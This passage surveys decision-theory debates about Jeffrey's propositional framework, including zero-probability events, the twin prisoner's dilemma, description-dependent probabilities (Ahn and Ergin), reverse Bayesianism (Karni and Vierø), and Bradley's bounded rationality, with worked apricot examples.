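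The austerity of Jeffrey's theory also has a drawback, because it leaves no place for propositions with probability zero other than the impossible one. Mongin and Baccelli call this unpalatable, because such events matter in game theory and in choices that unfold over time. The restriction also creates a difficulty for an agent that predicts its own choices. If a commuter becomes certain that she will take the bus, her algebra no longer contains "I walk", and she can no longer say that walking would have been worse.

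Herrmann and his co-authors accept that austerity rules out some reasoning about what might have been, and one of them, replying to a comment, considers this an advantage. He imagines somebody who repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100. When she finds her room empty and thinks "I should have entered the other one", the useful part of the thought is what it teaches her about the next pair of rooms. This works for repeated choices but offers little to someone who chooses only once.

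Another objection concerns cases where an agent's choice is evidence of what others will do. In Broome's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose each twin is 90% sure that the other will do the same as she does. In Jeffrey's theory, "I act nicely" then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Broome says most people nevertheless think it rational to be nasty, because each twin gets more by being nasty whatever the other does.

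Broome answers that Jeffrey's theory may be wrong about decisions but right about value. Learning that she was going to act nicely would be good news for a twin, and desirability measures how good the news is. Herrmann and his co-authors similarly distinguish a framework, which represents beliefs and desires, from a rule for choosing. One can combine Jeffrey's framework with a causal rule and so recommend the nasty act. An agent's goal is part of its valuations rather than its rule for choosing, so the twins example is no reason to avoid defining goals on propositions.

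### When the description itself changes

If desirability attaches to propositions, it should not matter how an agent groups them. In Jeffrey's theory it doesn't, because the probability of "the apricot is bad" is always the sum of the probabilities of the different ways of being bad. People are less consistent. Ahn and Ergin (2010), two economists, model this in *Framing Contingencies*. Their agent has a separate set of preferences for each partition π of the states into cells. She evaluates an act f by

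V_π(f) = Σ u(f(E)) · ν(E) / Σ ν(E),

where both sums run over the cells E of π. The function u gives the utility of the consequence that f has in a cell, and ν gives the cell a weight. The weights need not be additive, so two parts of a cell may together weigh more than the whole.

Suppose somebody values a sound apricot at 10, a bad one at 0, and a biscuit at 7. The cell "sound" has weight 4 and the cell "bad" has weight 1, so the chance of a bad apricot is 1/5. The apricot is therefore worth 8, and she takes it. If "bad" is then split into two cells, "mouldy" and "wormy", each with weight 1, the chance of a bad apricot rises to 2/6 even though the fruit has not changed. The apricot is now worth only 6.7, so she takes the biscuit.

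By the ordinary standards of probability, coarseness leads to error here, since the chance of a bad apricot cannot be both 1/5 and 1/3. But the error may instead come from the finer description, because a long list of unlikely defects can make someone too worried. Ahn and Ergin describe how a person chooses when her probabilities depend on the description. If her weights are additive, her probabilities are the same under every partition and she maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.

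Karni and Vierø don't consider a coarse description a defect. They construct states from the acts and consequences a person is aware of, and each state specifies which consequence every act would have. Someone who can take an apricot from the bowl or the crate, and knows that it may be sound or mouldy, has 2² = 4 states. If she discovers that fruit can also be wormy, she has 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If she instead discovers a third source of apricots, the pantry, she has 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two.

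At every stage, she maximises expected utility over the states she is aware of, and she is fully rational in doing so. To stay rational, she must also revise her beliefs by a rule that Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the relative probabilities of the old events the same. For example, if "both apricots are sound" had a probability of 0.6 and "only the one from the bowl is sound" had 0.3, they might fall to 0.5 and 0.25 after she learns about worms, still in a ratio of two to one. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get.

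Binmore's view of large worlds conflicts with this rule. He thinks someone may rationally consider E more likely than F at first, and F more likely than E once her set of states has changed, if she had not thought through the implications of the change beforehand. Nobody can do that in a large world. His example is the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, which forced people to reconsider matters they had never explored properly. Reverse Bayesianism seems right if a person learns only that something is possible. But anyone who learns about worms by finding one in the crate has also learned something about the crate, so she has good reason to change the ratio.

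Bradley goes furthest in treating the use of coarse descriptions as part of rationality. He wants principles for people with limited time and skill, and he denies that rationality requires them to be aware of every possibility or to have an opinion about everything. A more detailed description of a choice may include more of what matters, but it also takes more effort, and past some point the effort isn't worth it. Jeffrey's theory appeals to him because it lets people use the descriptions they have. Somebody choosing between walking and taking the bus needs to know how likely she is to be late either way, but she can leave out the rest of the universe's history.
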